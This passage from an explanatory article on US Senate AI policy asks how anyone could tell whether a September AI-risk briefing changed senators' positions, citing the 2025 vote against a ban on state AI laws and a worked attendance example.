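The election will more directly change who runs the committees. Sanders chaired the health, education and labour committee from 2023 to 2025 and is in line to chair it again when Democrats take the Senate in January. He could then invite Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra to testify in public, at least on AI and jobs. Frontier safety bills would mostly go to the Commerce Committee, where Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat. If the Senate holds many more AI hearings in 2027, the new majority will be a better explanation than the briefing.

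### How anyone could tell whether it worked

The defeat of a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 is an example of influence that can be traced. Cruz had tried to put the ban in a large budget bill and tied it to federal broadband grants. Axios (2025) reports that campaigners warned that states which regulated AI could lose their share of the full $42 billion broadband programme. When Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, accepted a weaker version, campaigners pointed to a loophole that they said would undo her state's protections for children and artists. She withdrew from the deal. Andrews reports that the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

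The campaigners may have exaggerated their part, and other senators had their own objections. But a specific argument was aimed at a particular senator, who then publicly changed her position before a vote. Nothing comparable is known about the September briefing.

An attendance list would be a start in measuring the briefing's effect, but it could mislead because senators who are already worried about AI are more likely to attend. Suppose 20 senators came and eight of them (40%) later backed a safety bill, compared with eight of the 80 who stayed away (10%). If seven of the eight attendees who backed the bill had supported similar bills before 16 September, the briefing could have won over at most one of them.

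The best evidence would therefore be a senator who had opposed binding rules, attended the briefing, and then changed position for a reason one of the speakers gave. A Republican who began calling for dangerous internal tests to require prior approval, and credited Cotra's account of the July attack, would be convincing. Support for an "FDA for AI" would be weaker evidence, because Sanders had put a similar approval rule in his data centre bill in March. Staff emails or early drafts might also reveal a change that a senator never explained in public.

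Some effects could take longer to appear, because a senator who understood the problem better after the briefing might do nothing until a bill reached the floor, and no bill did. The reintroduced bills will give the senators who attended a chance to act on what they heard, but by then they will also have seen the warnings from inside the companies, an election and a series of autumn outages that raised fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Unless they explain their reasons, it will be hard to tell how much the hour-long September briefing influenced them.
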